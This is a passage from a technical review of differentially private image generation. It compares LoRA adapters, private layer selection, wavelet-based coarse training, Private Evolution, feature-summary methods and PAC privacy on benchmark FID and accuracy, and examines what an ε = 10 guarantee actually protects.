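They then ran two experiments on 256 × 256 celebrity faces. The first tested text-to-image generation with a model pretrained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They tuned the model's attention layers, kept its text encoder frozen, and got an FID of 15.6 at ε = 10. In the other, a model pretrained on ImageNet generated faces labelled male or female, with an FID of 19.0 at ε = 10, 20.5 at ε = 5 and 25.6 at ε = 1. An earlier method that matches noisy average features had an FID of 41.8 at ε = 10. The text-to-image result may be partly due to overlap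 between the datasets, since LAION-400M probably contains many photographs of the same celebrities.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer weights. It leaves a pretrained matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and h columns, B is m × r and A is r × h, where the rank r is small. Training only A and B reduces the number of trained weights from m·h to r·(m + h). A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. With r = 16, the adapter has 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576, about 4% as many, which makes the norm of the noise vector about five times smaller. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the public one.

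Liu and colleagues tried adapters of several ranks on CelebA faces at 64 × 64, in a model with about 73 million weights. They trained every version for 70 passes over the data. The last two columns give FID.

| Trained part | Trained weights | Share of model | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attention modules | 8.0 million | 11% | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Adapters, rank 64 | 1.3 million | 1.7% | 16.0 | 22.3 |
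| Adapters, rank 8 | 160,000 | 0.22% | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Adapters, rank 4 | 80,000 | 0.11% | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Adapters, rank 1 | 20,000 | 0.03% | 22.6 | 26.3 |

(The paper gives 16,000 weights for rank 8, but its own percentage and the other ranks imply 160,000.)

Whole attention modules gave the best FID in the table at both budgets, so training fewer weights does not always help. The noise does seem to matter, because every adapter's FID was closer to that of the full modules at ε = 1 than at ε = 10. The most surprising result may be that training 20,000 weights was enough to reach an FID of 22.6, which suggests that adapting an ImageNet model to faces requires changing its weights in rather few directions.

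Tsai, Li and colleagues got much better results with adapters in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Their method, DP-LoRA, also adapts the output projection, the matrix each attention layer applies to its result, and averages the loss over four noised copies of each image. On CelebA at 64 × 64, it trained 479,000 of 120 million weights, or 0.40%. (They report 3.6%, which doesn't match these counts.) FID was 8.4 at ε = 10 and 12.0 at ε = 1, against DP-LDM's 14.3 and 21.1. On the 256 × 256 faces with male and female labels, DP-LoRA reached 17.2 and 20.0, against 19.0 and 25.6.

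The improvement on the smaller faces came mostly from other changes. An early version with rank-8 adapters, four noised copies and five epochs of public pretraining had an FID of 14.9 at ε = 10 and 21.4 at ε = 1. This was about the same as DP-LDM, with about a fiftieth of the trained weights. At ε = 1, extending the pretraining to 15 epochs lowered FID to 16.8, and doubling the rank lowered it to 15.8. Extending the pretraining again, to 40 epochs, lowered it to 14.3, and adapting the output projection lowered it to 12.1. The longer pretraining therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total gain.

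Tsai and colleagues list 72 million trained weights for DP-LDM on this dataset, while Liu and colleagues give 8.0 million. Since 72 million is close to the total size of Liu and colleagues' diffusion model, Tsai and colleagues may have counted the frozen weights as trained.

Tsai and colleagues also argue that adapters keep the model close to its pretrained weights even under heavy noise. But a low rank limits the directions in which a matrix can move, not how far. Liu and colleagues measured this distance for their own adapters at ε = 10. The adapters' total size was 365, compared with 136 for the pretrained matrices they modified, while whole attention modules had moved by only 74. Tsai and colleagues further argue that fewer weights allow a smaller clipping norm C and so less noise. Lowering C also shrinks the clipped gradients, so it helps only to the extent that the adapters' gradients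 are already shorter.

Training too little of the model also hurts quality. In the final version, rank 8 gave an FID of 10.0, worse than the 8.4 at rank 16. Tsai and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the text encoder and leaves the image model unchanged. With Stable Diffusion on 512 × 512 faces, its FID was 48.9 at ε = 10 and still 41.1 without any privacy noise, so a learned word was not enough to describe the dataset.

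### Choosing the matrices privately

Stable Diffusion and its variants have about a billion weights, and adapting all of their attention layers privately can give very poor results. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied DP-LoRA to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CIFAR-10 as the private dataset. At ε = 10, classifiers trained on the generated images reached 13.3% accuracy, barely above guessing, and FID was 384. When they adapted every attention layer except the one in the middle block, accuracy rose to 69.7% and FID fell to 31.3.

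Finding the fragile layers by trial and error would use private data without accounting for it. DP-SAPF makes the choice in one noisy measurement before training:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every private image, with respect to all the query, key and value matrices.
2. Join these gradients into one long vector per image, clip it to length C_s, and average over the images.
3. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ_s·C_s/N to every entry, where N is the approximate number of images.
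4. Split the noisy average back into matrices and keep the ones with the largest norms.

DP-SGD then trains adapters on the selected matrices only. A large average gradient suggests that a matrix needs to change, and is also more likely to stand out from the privacy noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 96 candidate matrices. Choosing 20% of them gives 19, all value matrices and most in cross-attention. Results changed little for shares between 20% and 50%, but on CelebA they collapsed between 60% and 70%.

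Gong and colleagues report that selection with σ_s = 5 accounts for 0.17% of the total Rényi privacy loss on CelebA at ε = 10 and 12.92% at ε = 1. These shares depend on the Rényi order and seem to understate the privacy loss from selection. With CelebA's δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the conversion formula gives one release at σ_s = 5 an ε of 1.1 on its own. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 0.9, which would use up most of a total budget of 1. But selection also works with much more noise. At σ_s = 25 its ε is only about 0.2, and accuracy at a total ε of 1 was 83.8%, compared with 84.2% at σ_s = 5.

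Gong and colleagues compared several ways of using Stable Diffusion 1.5 at ε = 10. OCTMNIST is a set of retinal scans in four classes. The figures are downstream accuracies.

| Dataset | No private tuning | DP-LoRA, all attention layers | DP-SAPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, 256 × 256 | 89.6% | 66.3% | 90.2% |
| OCTMNIST | 25.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Camelyon | 61.1% | 62.1% | 79.9% |

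DP-SAPF is on average 31 points more accurate than DP-LoRA here, but DP-LoRA had failed, since it did much worse on CIFAR-10 and CelebA than the public model with no tuning. A fairer comparison is with adapters on only the cross-attention query matrices, which Gong and colleagues picked by hand. These adapters reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on CelebA, and DP-SAPF's automatic selection improved on them by 2.6 and 4.4 points. The hand-picked version had a slightly better FID on CIFAR-10. Choosing matrices at random gave only 16.2% accuracy.

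The collapse may also depend on the training settings. In the same experiments, tuning the attention layers, as DP-LDM does, gave an FID of 282 on CelebA. In *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) used DP-LDM on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a closely related model, and got an FID of 22.9 on a similar set of faces at the same ε.

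### Learning only the coarse picture

Bayrooti and colleagues' method, DP-Wavelet, reduces what must be learned privately by training on only a coarse version of each private image and leaving the fine detail to a public model. Instead of a diffusion model, it uses an autoregressive transformer, which generates an image one token at a time.

A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from detail. The Haar version turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one sum and three differences. If a block has 10 and 8 in the top row and 6 and 4 in the bottom row, the sum is 28, left minus right is 4, top minus bottom is 8, and one diagonal minus the other is 0. These four numbers are enough to recover the pixels. The sums form a picture with half the height and width, and transforming that picture gives a coarser one. For a 256 × 256 image, three rounds leave a 32 × 32 picture with a sixty-fourth as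 many numbers as the original.

DP-SGD trains the transformer to predict the tokens of this 32 × 32 picture from a caption, updating only the weights responsible for coarse tokens. To produce an image, the tuned transformer generates the coarse tokens. The original public transformer then adds the tokens for the differences, and a public decoder turns the whole sequence into pixels. These later steps are post-processing, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

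The method leaves ε unchanged but limits private training to the coarse part of each image. Each image's gradient can have length at most C, and none of that length goes to learning skin texture or sharp edges. Most of an image's energy, the sum of its squared coefficients, is in the coarse part, so Bayrooti and colleagues expect its gradients to stand out better from the noise. They also expect fine detail to be generic enough for a public model to supply. If they are wrong about the detail, image quality will suffer, but the privacy guarantee will still hold because the private training never uses it. The guarantee doesn't cover the captions, which the method treats as public.

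They compared DP-Wavelet with DP-LDM and with DP-LlamaGen, another autoregressive model in which DP-SGD trains every transformer weight. These are FIDs on captioned celebrity faces:

| Training | DP-Wavelet | DP-LDM | DP-LlamaGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 54.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Tuned, ε = 1 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 74.2 |
| Tuned, ε = 10 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 63.7 |
| Tuned without privacy | 18.2 | 25.7 | 32.5 |

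The comparison with DP-LlamaGen supports the coarse-to-fine idea. Going from no privacy to ε = 10 raised DP-Wavelet's FID by 4 points and DP-LlamaGen's by 31. The models differ in other ways, so the wavelets may not explain the whole gap.

DP-Wavelet's lead over DP-LDM at ε = 10 is too small to mean much, and at ε = 1 DP-Wavelet is clearly behind. DP-LDM's baseline also looks poorly tuned, since it did worse without privacy than with it, and Liu and colleagues had reported a score of 15.6 for their own text-to-image model. On MS-COCO, a varied set of captioned photographs, DP-LDM had an FID of 12.3 at ε = 10 and DP-Wavelet had 19.4. Stable Diffusion started with an advantage there, since its FID was 13.2 before any private tuning. Bayrooti and colleagues found that the coarse pictures already had much of the right layout and colour, so they attribute the remaining gap to the public model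 that adds the detail.

### The same methods in one benchmark

The DPImageBench benchmark helps separate the effect of freezing weights from that of using a latent model. Gong and colleagues ran four relevant versions, all with ImageNet pretraining and diffusion networks of 3.8 million weights. Two work directly on pixels, with one training every weight and the other training only the parts that DP-LDM trains. Each cell gives downstream accuracy at ε = 1, then at ε = 10.

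| Dataset | Pixels, all weights | Pixels, attention only | DP-LDM | DP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 / 97.4% | 78.8 / 94.4% | 44.2 / 95.5% | 82.2 / 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.2 / 85.4% | 75.9 / 81.6% | 62.3 / 86.3% | 63.5 / 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3 / 70.1% | 63.0 / 69.9% | 41.7 / 64.8% | 64.6 / 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9 / 17.3% | 6.0 / 19.9% | 3.5 / 16.9% | 4.3 / 33.2% |
| EuroSAT | 46.6 / 73.8% | 48.1 / 73.1% | 65.1 / 78.8% | 70.7 / 83.6% |
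| CelebA | 89.4 / 94.0% | 84.4 / 89.1% | 85.8 / 92.4% | 87.0 / 92.0% |
| Camelyon | 85.2 / 84.8% | 84.0 / 84.7% | 81.9 / 84.7% | 84.1 / 87.0% |

Freezing most of the pixel model brought no consistent benefit. At ε = 1, where reducing noise should help most, it gained 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 15.7 on MNIST. Freezing part of a network this small removes little noise, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models with a billion weights.

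DP-LoRA beat DP-LDM on all seven datasets at ε = 1 and on five at ε = 10, which fits the idea that smaller adapters help most when the noise is strong. At ε = 10, DP-LoRA had the highest accuracy of any method in the benchmark on CIFAR-100, EuroSAT and Camelyon. Its 87.0% accuracy on Camelyon is close to the 87.7% of a classifier trained on the real images.

A strict privacy budget removes much of this advantage. On CIFAR-100, DP-LoRA falls from 33.2% to 4.3%, although every method does poorly there at ε = 1. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are better evidence, because the pixel model that trains all its weights remains accurate on both at ε = 1 while the two latent methods lose 15 to 51 points.

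The latent models also score badly on FID. On MNIST at ε = 10, DP-LDM had an FID of 99.1 and DP-LoRA 95.4, compared with 3.8 for the fully tuned pixel model. Much of the gap comes from image size. The FIDs fell to 13.4 and 12.1 when Gong and colleagues enlarged the 28 × 28 digits to 32 × 32, as the original versions of both methods do. But on CIFAR-10, where images are already 32 × 32, DP-LoRA still had a worse FID than the pixel model (27.8 compared with 18.4), even though a classifier trained on its images performed better.

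Latent models were more useful for larger pictures. On CelebA at 128 × 128 and ε = 10, DP-LDM had the benchmark's best accuracy, 83.6%, but its FID was 156. DP-SAPF did much better at 256 × 256, with 90.2% accuracy and an FID of 23.6, probably mainly because it uses Stable Diffusion, whose public training already covers large pictures of people. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the billion-weight model had no such advantage, and DP-SAPF reached 74.6%, compared with 77.2% for DP-LoRA with the benchmark's 3.8-million-weight network.

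### When the frozen part has never seen similar images

In a latent model, the decoder produces every generated image. If it was trained on everyday photographs and can't reproduce some texture in a medical scan, tuning the diffusion model won't add that texture. The diffusion model's frozen layers limit the output less strictly, because the tuned attention layers can combine their features in new ways, though they can't create features the frozen layers never learned.

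Tsai and colleagues tested DP-LoRA on CelebA at 32 × 32 after pretraining on different public datasets. FID was 7.7 at ε = 10 with ImageNet pretraining and 39.3 with CIFAR-10, which has animals and vehicles but no class of people. Accuracy at telling men from women was nearly the same, at 93.9% with ImageNet and 93.3% with CIFAR-10. Pretraining on the less familiar images therefore made the output less realistic but preserved almost all the information needed for this simple task.

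On MNIST, accuracy may fall as well. Tsai and colleagues pretrained on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and reached 96.4% at ε = 1. The benchmark's version of DP-LoRA, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, reached 82.2%. The two versions also differ in network and training settings, so the public data may explain only part of the gap.

For medical images, the frozen model can limit accuracy more than the privacy noise does. Removing the noise entirely from DP-SAPF raised accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 46.2% to 50.3% on the retinal scans and from 79.9% to 81.2% on Camelyon. Training only selected matrices also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it reached 76.9% without privacy, compared with 82.4% for adapters on all the attention layers.

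Choosing a public model that seems closer to the private data doesn't reliably improve the results. Before private tuning, Prompt2med, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images, had a much better FID on the retinal scans than Stable Diffusion 1.5 (128 compared with 239). After tuning at ε = 10, its FID was worse (99 compared with 78) and its accuracy was slightly lower.

DP-Wavelet faces a similar risk with fine detail. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest using it for medical imaging, but they tested it on faces and everyday photographs, where the texture of skin or grass only has to look plausible. In a tissue slide, fine texture may be what distinguishes a tumour from healthy cells. A public model would fill in that texture without having trained on the private slides, and a classifier trained on the results could learn the wrong signs of a tumour.

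## When does another private method do better?

A data owner who wants only a classifier can train it directly on the real images with DP-SGD. This is usually more accurate than training it on synthetic images, when both approaches are well tuned. Synthetic images make more sense when many people will use the data, or when its uses aren't yet known. Private Evolution, another way to make them, takes noisy votes on the output of an existing generator. It does very well on everyday photographs but fails on handwritten digits. Methods that add noise to a short summary of the data work best under very strict privacy budgets. PAC privacy offers a different guarantee, which can protect people with unusual data less than differential privacy does.

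### Training the classifier directly

In theory, classifiers trained on synthetic images can't beat the best direct method. Training a private generator and fitting a classifier to its output is itself a way to make a private classifier, and the ε stays the same because the second step is post-processing. So if synthetic images give better results in a comparison, the direct method was not the best possible one.

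Dockhorn and colleagues compared the two approaches using three classifiers: logistic regression, a small fully connected network and a convolutional network (CNN). Each cell gives two accuracies, first for a classifier trained on real images with DP-SGD, then for an ordinary classifier trained on 60,000 images from their diffusion model.

| Dataset | ε | Logistic regression | Fully connected | CNN |
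|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 83.8 / 81.0% | 82.0 / 81.7% | 69.9 / 86.3% |
| MNIST | 1 | 89.1 / 86.7% | 89.6 / 91.6% | 88.2 / 95.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | 91.6 / 90.8% | 92.9 / 94.8% | 96.4 / 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 74.8 / 70.4% | 73.9 / 71.3% | 59.5 / 72.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 79.6 / 76.3% | 79.6 / 76.9% | 70.5 / 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 83.3 / 81.1% | 83.9 / 83.0% | 77.1 / 86.2% |

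Training directly with DP-SGD did better than training on synthetic images in every test with logistic regression, but worse in every test with the CNN. Logistic regression has only 7,850 weights here, so DP-SGD adds little noise to it. A CNN is harder to train privately, but it can train on synthetic images without any noise because DP-SGD already added the noise when training the generator.

An owner who trains a classifier directly can also choose its type, so comparing the best figures in each row is fairer. By this measure, direct training on Fashion-MNIST leads synthetic images by 2.5 points at ε = 0.2, is level at ε = 1 and trails by 2.3 points at ε = 10. On MNIST, synthetic images lead at all three values of ε.

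That lead depends on comparison with a weak baseline, at least at ε = 10. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a direct MNIST classifier with De and colleagues' recipe and reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained on their generated digits. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10, where De and colleagues' direct classifier reached 96.6% at ε = 8 and training on synthetic images gave at most 88.0% at ε = 10.

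On the tissue patches of Camelyon17, synthetic images did slightly better, with 91.1% accuracy against 90.5%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic patches made the classifier rely less on the training hospitals' stain colours, which differ from those in the test patches, but a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence for this.

Private classifiers do worse on medical images than their CIFAR-10 results suggest. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) tested them on chest X-rays and on retinal photographs of people with diabetes. A network pretrained on ImageNet and tuned with DP-SGD reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The table gives their medical results as AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which is 50% for guessing.

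| Method | X-rays: ε = 1 / ε = 8 / no privacy | Retinas: ε = 1 / ε = 8 / no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5 / 82.6 / 87.6% | 69.3 / 80.8 / 83.6% |
| Same network from scratch | 76.9 / 78.7 / 87.3% | 55.5 / 57.7 / 62.0% |
| Fixed wavelet filters and a small CNN | 78.2 / 79.7 / 80.7% | 63.7 / 67.4 / 69.3% |

At ε = 1, hand-designed filters do almost as well on X-rays as a network pretrained on more than a million photographs. Pretraining helps much more on retinal images. The best published private result on the X-rays is higher, at 86.3% for ε = 1, and used a larger version of ImageNet. The X-ray set has about 3.5 images per patient, so ε = 1 per image means ε of about 3.5 for a typical patient.

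Mokhtari and colleagues also found that techniques developed on CIFAR-10 don't always work on medical images. Averaging over several altered copies of each image generally helped on X-rays but not on retinal images. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues borrowed this technique from private classifiers to train their diffusion model, so it may not help every medical image generator either. The benchmark doesn't include classifiers trained on synthetic images, so how synthetic X-rays would compare is still unknown.

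### What a private classifier can't do

A private classifier performs one task, and training another on the same private images uses more of the privacy budget. By simple addition, ten classifiers with a total ε of 10 get ε = 1 each. Dockhorn and colleagues report 88.2% accuracy for a CNN trained directly on MNIST at ε = 1. A CNN trained on their synthetic dataset made at ε = 10 reached 98.1%, and that dataset can train any number of CNNs without using more of the budget. The real difference is smaller, because tighter privacy accounting would leave each direct classifier somewhat more than a tenth of the budget.

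Trial runs also use privacy budget. Someone who tries thirty learning rates with DP-SGD trains thirty private classifiers, and all of them count towards the budget even if only one is published. Trials on synthetic images use no additional budget, but they help only if the settings that work best on synthetic images also work best on real ones.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested model selection with synthetic CIFAR-10 images in two situations. In the first, an outside party trains models on synthetic images, picks the best one and releases it, so the models need to rank similarly on synthetic and real test images. In the second, the outside party only recommends a type of network and its settings, and the data owner trains that network on the real images for internal use. This is a harder test because the ranking must also hold when the training data changes from synthetic to real.

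In both cases, the synthetic images were good enough to find the best or second-best choice overall, but not to decide the details within one type of network. An owner could therefore narrow the choices with the synthetic images, then use the privacy budget for a few direct runs.

### Voting for images from an existing generator

Private Evolution, which Lin and colleagues presented at the 2024 ICLR conference, involves no training on the private images. It needs only a generator that can make new images and variations of a given image. A diffusion model can make variations by partly noising an image and denoising it again. As Gong and colleagues describe the method, it repeats a simple loop:

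1. The generator makes a set of candidate images.
2. Each private image votes for the candidate it most resembles.
3. The owner adds normal noise to every vote count.
4. The generator makes variations of the candidates with the most votes, and these become the next candidates.

Suppose the private set has 600 photographs of cats and 400 of boats, and the generator offers a tabby cat, a fox, a sailing boat, a beach and a teapot. The votes might be 520, 80, 390, 10 and 0. After the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, the counts might be 528, 68, 384, 7 and 14. The owner discards the images with counts below 30 and divides the next 100 images among the other three in proportion to their counts, which gives 54 variations of the cat, 7 of the fox and 39 of the boat. In the next round, cats that look more like the private ones get more votes.

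Each private image contributes one vote per round, so adding an image changes one count by 1. The noise multiplier in the example is therefore 10. Ten such rounds have the same total privacy loss as a single release with a multiplier of 10/√10, or about 3.2, and the Rényi formula gives ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The amount of noise needed doesn't depend on the generator's size, so a model with a billion weights needs no more than one with a million. The generator can be a commercial online service, because it never receives a private image. The number of candidates does matter. If 1,000 private images spread their votes over 60,000 candidates, almost every count is 0 or 1 and disappears in the noise.

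Voting can only select from what the generator can make. Gong and colleagues' benchmark shows how much this matters. The table compares Private Evolution with the diffusion model they pretrained on ImageNet and tuned with DP-SGD, both at ε = 10.

| Dataset | FID, Private Evolution / diffusion | Accuracy, Private Evolution / diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 / 18.4 | 75.3 / 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.6 / 19.9 | 24.9 / 17.3% |
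| CelebA | 22.0 / 8.1 | 74.2 / 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.1 / 6.2 | 57.8 / 85.4% |
| EuroSAT | 48.1 / 24.2 | 36.8 / 73.8% |
| MNIST | 45.3 / 3.8 | 32.7 / 97.4% |

Private Evolution does better on both FID and accuracy for the two datasets of everyday objects, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worse on both for every other dataset. Its FID on CIFAR-10 is the lowest in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, its 15.4% accuracy is the highest, though every method scores low there.

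A larger privacy budget doesn't make the other method work well on unfamiliar images. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 raised its MNIST accuracy only from 27.9% to 32.7%. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, 8% of its output lay close to a real image, compared with 57% for the tuned diffusion model. DP-SGD does better here because it changes the generator, which can then learn to draw digits even if it was first trained on photographs.

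Private Evolution also works better for larger images. On CelebA at 128 × 128, its FID was 59.4, while no method trained with DP-SGD got below 106. But a classifier trained on its faces was only 68.9% accurate at telling men from women, compared with 83.6% for DP-LDM, which tunes part of a latent diffusion model. One likely reason is that the votes favor images that resemble private photographs overall, and a face can match a photograph's pose, lighting and background without matching its label.

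A later version of Private Evolution uses simulators, such as computer-graphics programs, instead of a neural network to make the candidates and their variations. For digits, a program that draws text can vary the font, thickness and slant, which gives far better candidates than a model trained on photographs. This helps wherever a good simulator already exists. The same limit applies, since voting can't produce a shape the program can't draw.

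### Adding noise to a summary

DP-MERF reads the private images only once. It uses the random cosine and sine features that FETA-Pro later adopted for its warm-up. The owner averages these features over all the private images, adds normal noise to the average, and trains a generator to make

‖μ̃ − (1/M) · Σⱼ φ(Gen(zⱼ))‖²

as small as possible. Here φ turns an image into its list of features, μ̃ is the noisy average for the private images, and the sum runs over M generated images. This is an approximate form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of images. After the single noisy release, training can go on for as long as the owner likes.

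Under a strict privacy budget, noise distorts the average much less than it distorts a gradient. For the benchmark's 55,000 Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 0.2, ignoring class labels, the formula for a single Gaussian release gives a noise multiplier of about 26. One image changes the average by at most 1/55,000, so the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. With 10,000 entries, the noise vector has a length of about 0.05, while the average has a length of up to 1, so the ratio of noise to signal is about 0.05 at best. In Dockhorn and colleagues' MNIST run at the same ε, the corresponding ratio was 27 in each update and 0.4 at best over the whole run.

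DP-Kernel computes the discrepancy loss without random features and adds noise to it. Gong and colleagues explain that the method aims to avoid the error from DP-MERF's random approximation and its tendency to produce images that are too similar.

DP-Kernel (71.2%) and DP-MERF (70.6%) had the highest accuracies in the benchmark on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2. They hardly improve with a larger privacy budget, as these accuracies at ε = 1 and ε = 10 show. DPDM is Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model trained from scratch.

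| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 80.3 → 81.3% | 62.2 → 62.2% | 81.0 → 81.2% |
| DP-Kernel | 94.0 → 93.6% | 68.4 → 70.0% | 83.0 → 83.7% |
| DPDM | 89.2 → 97.7% | 76.4 → 85.6% | 74.5 → 91.8% |

At ε = 10 the summary has almost no noise left, but no budget can restore the information that averaging removed. DP-SGD can use a larger budget because each update computes new gradients from the data, and these depend on what the model still gets wrong. The summary methods also produce worse-looking images. At ε = 10 on Fashion-MNIST, DP-MERF has an FID of 106.4 and DP-Kernel 74.2, compared with 17.1 for DPDM.

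DP-Kernel is still competitive with DPDM at ε = 1. Without any public data, it beats DPDM on MNIST and CelebA in the table and scores slightly higher on EuroSAT (50.2% versus 48.8%).

The lead at ε = 0.2 is less certain. DP-MERF's accuracy is eight points higher there than at ε = 10, even though less noise should not reduce accuracy, so results must vary by several points between runs or set-ups. Dockhorn and colleagues' DPDM also reached 72.3% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, above both summary methods, though with a different classifier and δ. For the same comparison, they trained PEARL, another method based on Fourier features, and its best accuracy was 70.8% at ε = 0.2 and 73.2% at ε = 10. DPDM and the summary methods therefore look about equal on this dataset under a very strict privacy budget, but the summary methods need far less computation.

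Better features can preserve more information about the data. DP-MEPF, a successor to DP-MERF, averages features from a network trained on public images. DPDM uses no public data but still beat DP-MEPF in 22 of 24 comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both exceptions were on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2.

### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas introduced a different guarantee, PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, in 2023. It limits how much a published result helps an attacker reconstruct the private data. The attacker knows the distribution that the data came from, so they already have some chance of guessing an image, and the guarantee keeps that chance from rising much after publication.

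The usual way to prove this is to bound the mutual information between the dataset X and the output M(X), which measures how much the output reveals about the data on average. If p₀ is the attacker's chance of success beforehand and p₁ the chance afterwards, then

p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X)) ≤ β

where β is the budget in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models*, give two reasons to prefer PAC privacy. First, one can estimate how much noise is needed by running an algorithm many times and measuring how much its output varies, without clipping or a proof about the algorithm's inner workings. Second, the noise depends on how many directions the output actually varies in, so a model with many weights doesn't necessarily need more noise.

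PAC privacy is weaker because it limits leakage only on average. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including one with a very unusual patient. Suppose a program publishes a patient's entire scan whenever it shows a condition that occurs in one dataset in a million. If a scan contains 10,000 nats of information, the average leak is about 0.01 nats, which would satisfy a very strict PAC budget. Differential privacy rules the program out for any δ below 1, because removing that patient's scan changes the output completely. PAC privacy also depends on having the right distribution for the data, while differential privacy requires no assumption about it.

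Xu and colleagues built the first diffusion model with a PAC analysis. It extends DPGEN, the image generator whose claimed differential privacy guarantee did not hold, by adding Gaussian noise to its training images. In a step they call heuristic, a classifier also pushes each face during sampling towards a randomly chosen attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, to hide whether the original person smiled.

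They compared models by estimating how much more noise each model's output would need to satisfy a fixed PAC budget. On CelebA, their model needed noise of length 328.8, against 335.8 for DPDM at ε = 10. This 2% difference is weak evidence about privacy because the estimate depends on how much the generated images vary, and a generator that made the same face every time would need no noise.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, apply the idea to the weights instead. They train a small adapter for Stable Diffusion, or for a compact version of it, without any privacy protection. They repeat the training 96 times on random resamples of the private images, measure how the adapter varies, and add noise once to a final adapter. If its standard deviation in direction i is sᵢ, the noise in that direction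 has variance

sᵢ · (s₁ + s₂ + … ) / (2β)

If two directions have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and β = 1, their noise variances are 6 and 2. Directions that hardly change between resamples carry little information about the data, so they get little noise.

The proof assumes that the owner knows the true variation between runs, but 96 runs are too few to determine it. One of their adapters is a learned word represented by 768 numbers, and the differences among 96 runs span at most 95 independent directions. The formula adds no noise in the remaining directions, even though a new run would differ in those too.

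Miao and colleagues report better results with PAC privacy than with DP-SGD at matched levels of privacy, but the levels match only for an attacker whose initial chance of success is 4.7%. They convert ε = 3 into a β of about 2.7 nats by equating the two limits at that initial chance, which both guarantees then allow to rise to 95%. If the initial chance is 0.1%, ε = 3 limits the final chance to about 2%, while 2.7 nats allow about 49%. PAC privacy does have the advantage that β covers the entire dataset at once, while ε covers one image.

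Miao and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline is weak. At ε = 10 on Fashion-MNIST, their classifiers reached 43.1% accuracy with the PAC method and 37.2% with DP-SGD, while DPDM reached 85.6% in Gong and colleagues' benchmark. The set-ups differ, but Miao and colleagues ran DP-SGD with batches of 8 images, while DPDM uses thousands, and DP-SGD's noise harms training most when batches are small. The PAC method reached only 52.6% at a budget matched to ε = 50, close to its result without noise.

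The PAC method outperforms DP-SGD more clearly when there are only a few private images. Miao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 12 photographs of a person and scored how closely the generated faces matched that person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At ε = 10, the score was 0.103 with the PAC method and 0.002 with DP-SGD. With so few photographs, differential privacy prevents the model from learning much about the face. This is a drawback for someone who wants pictures of themselves, but a patient in a small medical dataset would want that protection.

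## How far can the published privacy guarantees and scores be trusted?

On its own, a guarantee of ε = 10 ensures almost no privacy. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD protects people better than the guarantee alone implies, and published attacks on privately trained diffusion models have revealed little. But the guarantee covers individual images, not people, and the proofs for two published methods don't support their stated guarantees. Published accuracies also tend to be somewhat too high, because several papers used the test images to choose their classifiers.

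### What ε = 10 allows

At ε = 10, adding one image to the training set may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose an attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members. The definition then limits the share of members it correctly flags to 22,000 × 1%, which is no limit because it exceeds 100%. Applying the inequality to the images the test does not flag shows only that the test must miss at least about one member in 22,000.

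Gaussian noise satisfies the definition at every ε, with a different δ for each, so the pair (ε, δ) is only one point on a curve. The noise that gives ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ also gives ε = 3 at δ = 0.184. That δ is too large to publish as a guarantee, but this second pair still limits the test to detecting at most 20.1 × 1% + 18.4%, or 38.5%, of members.

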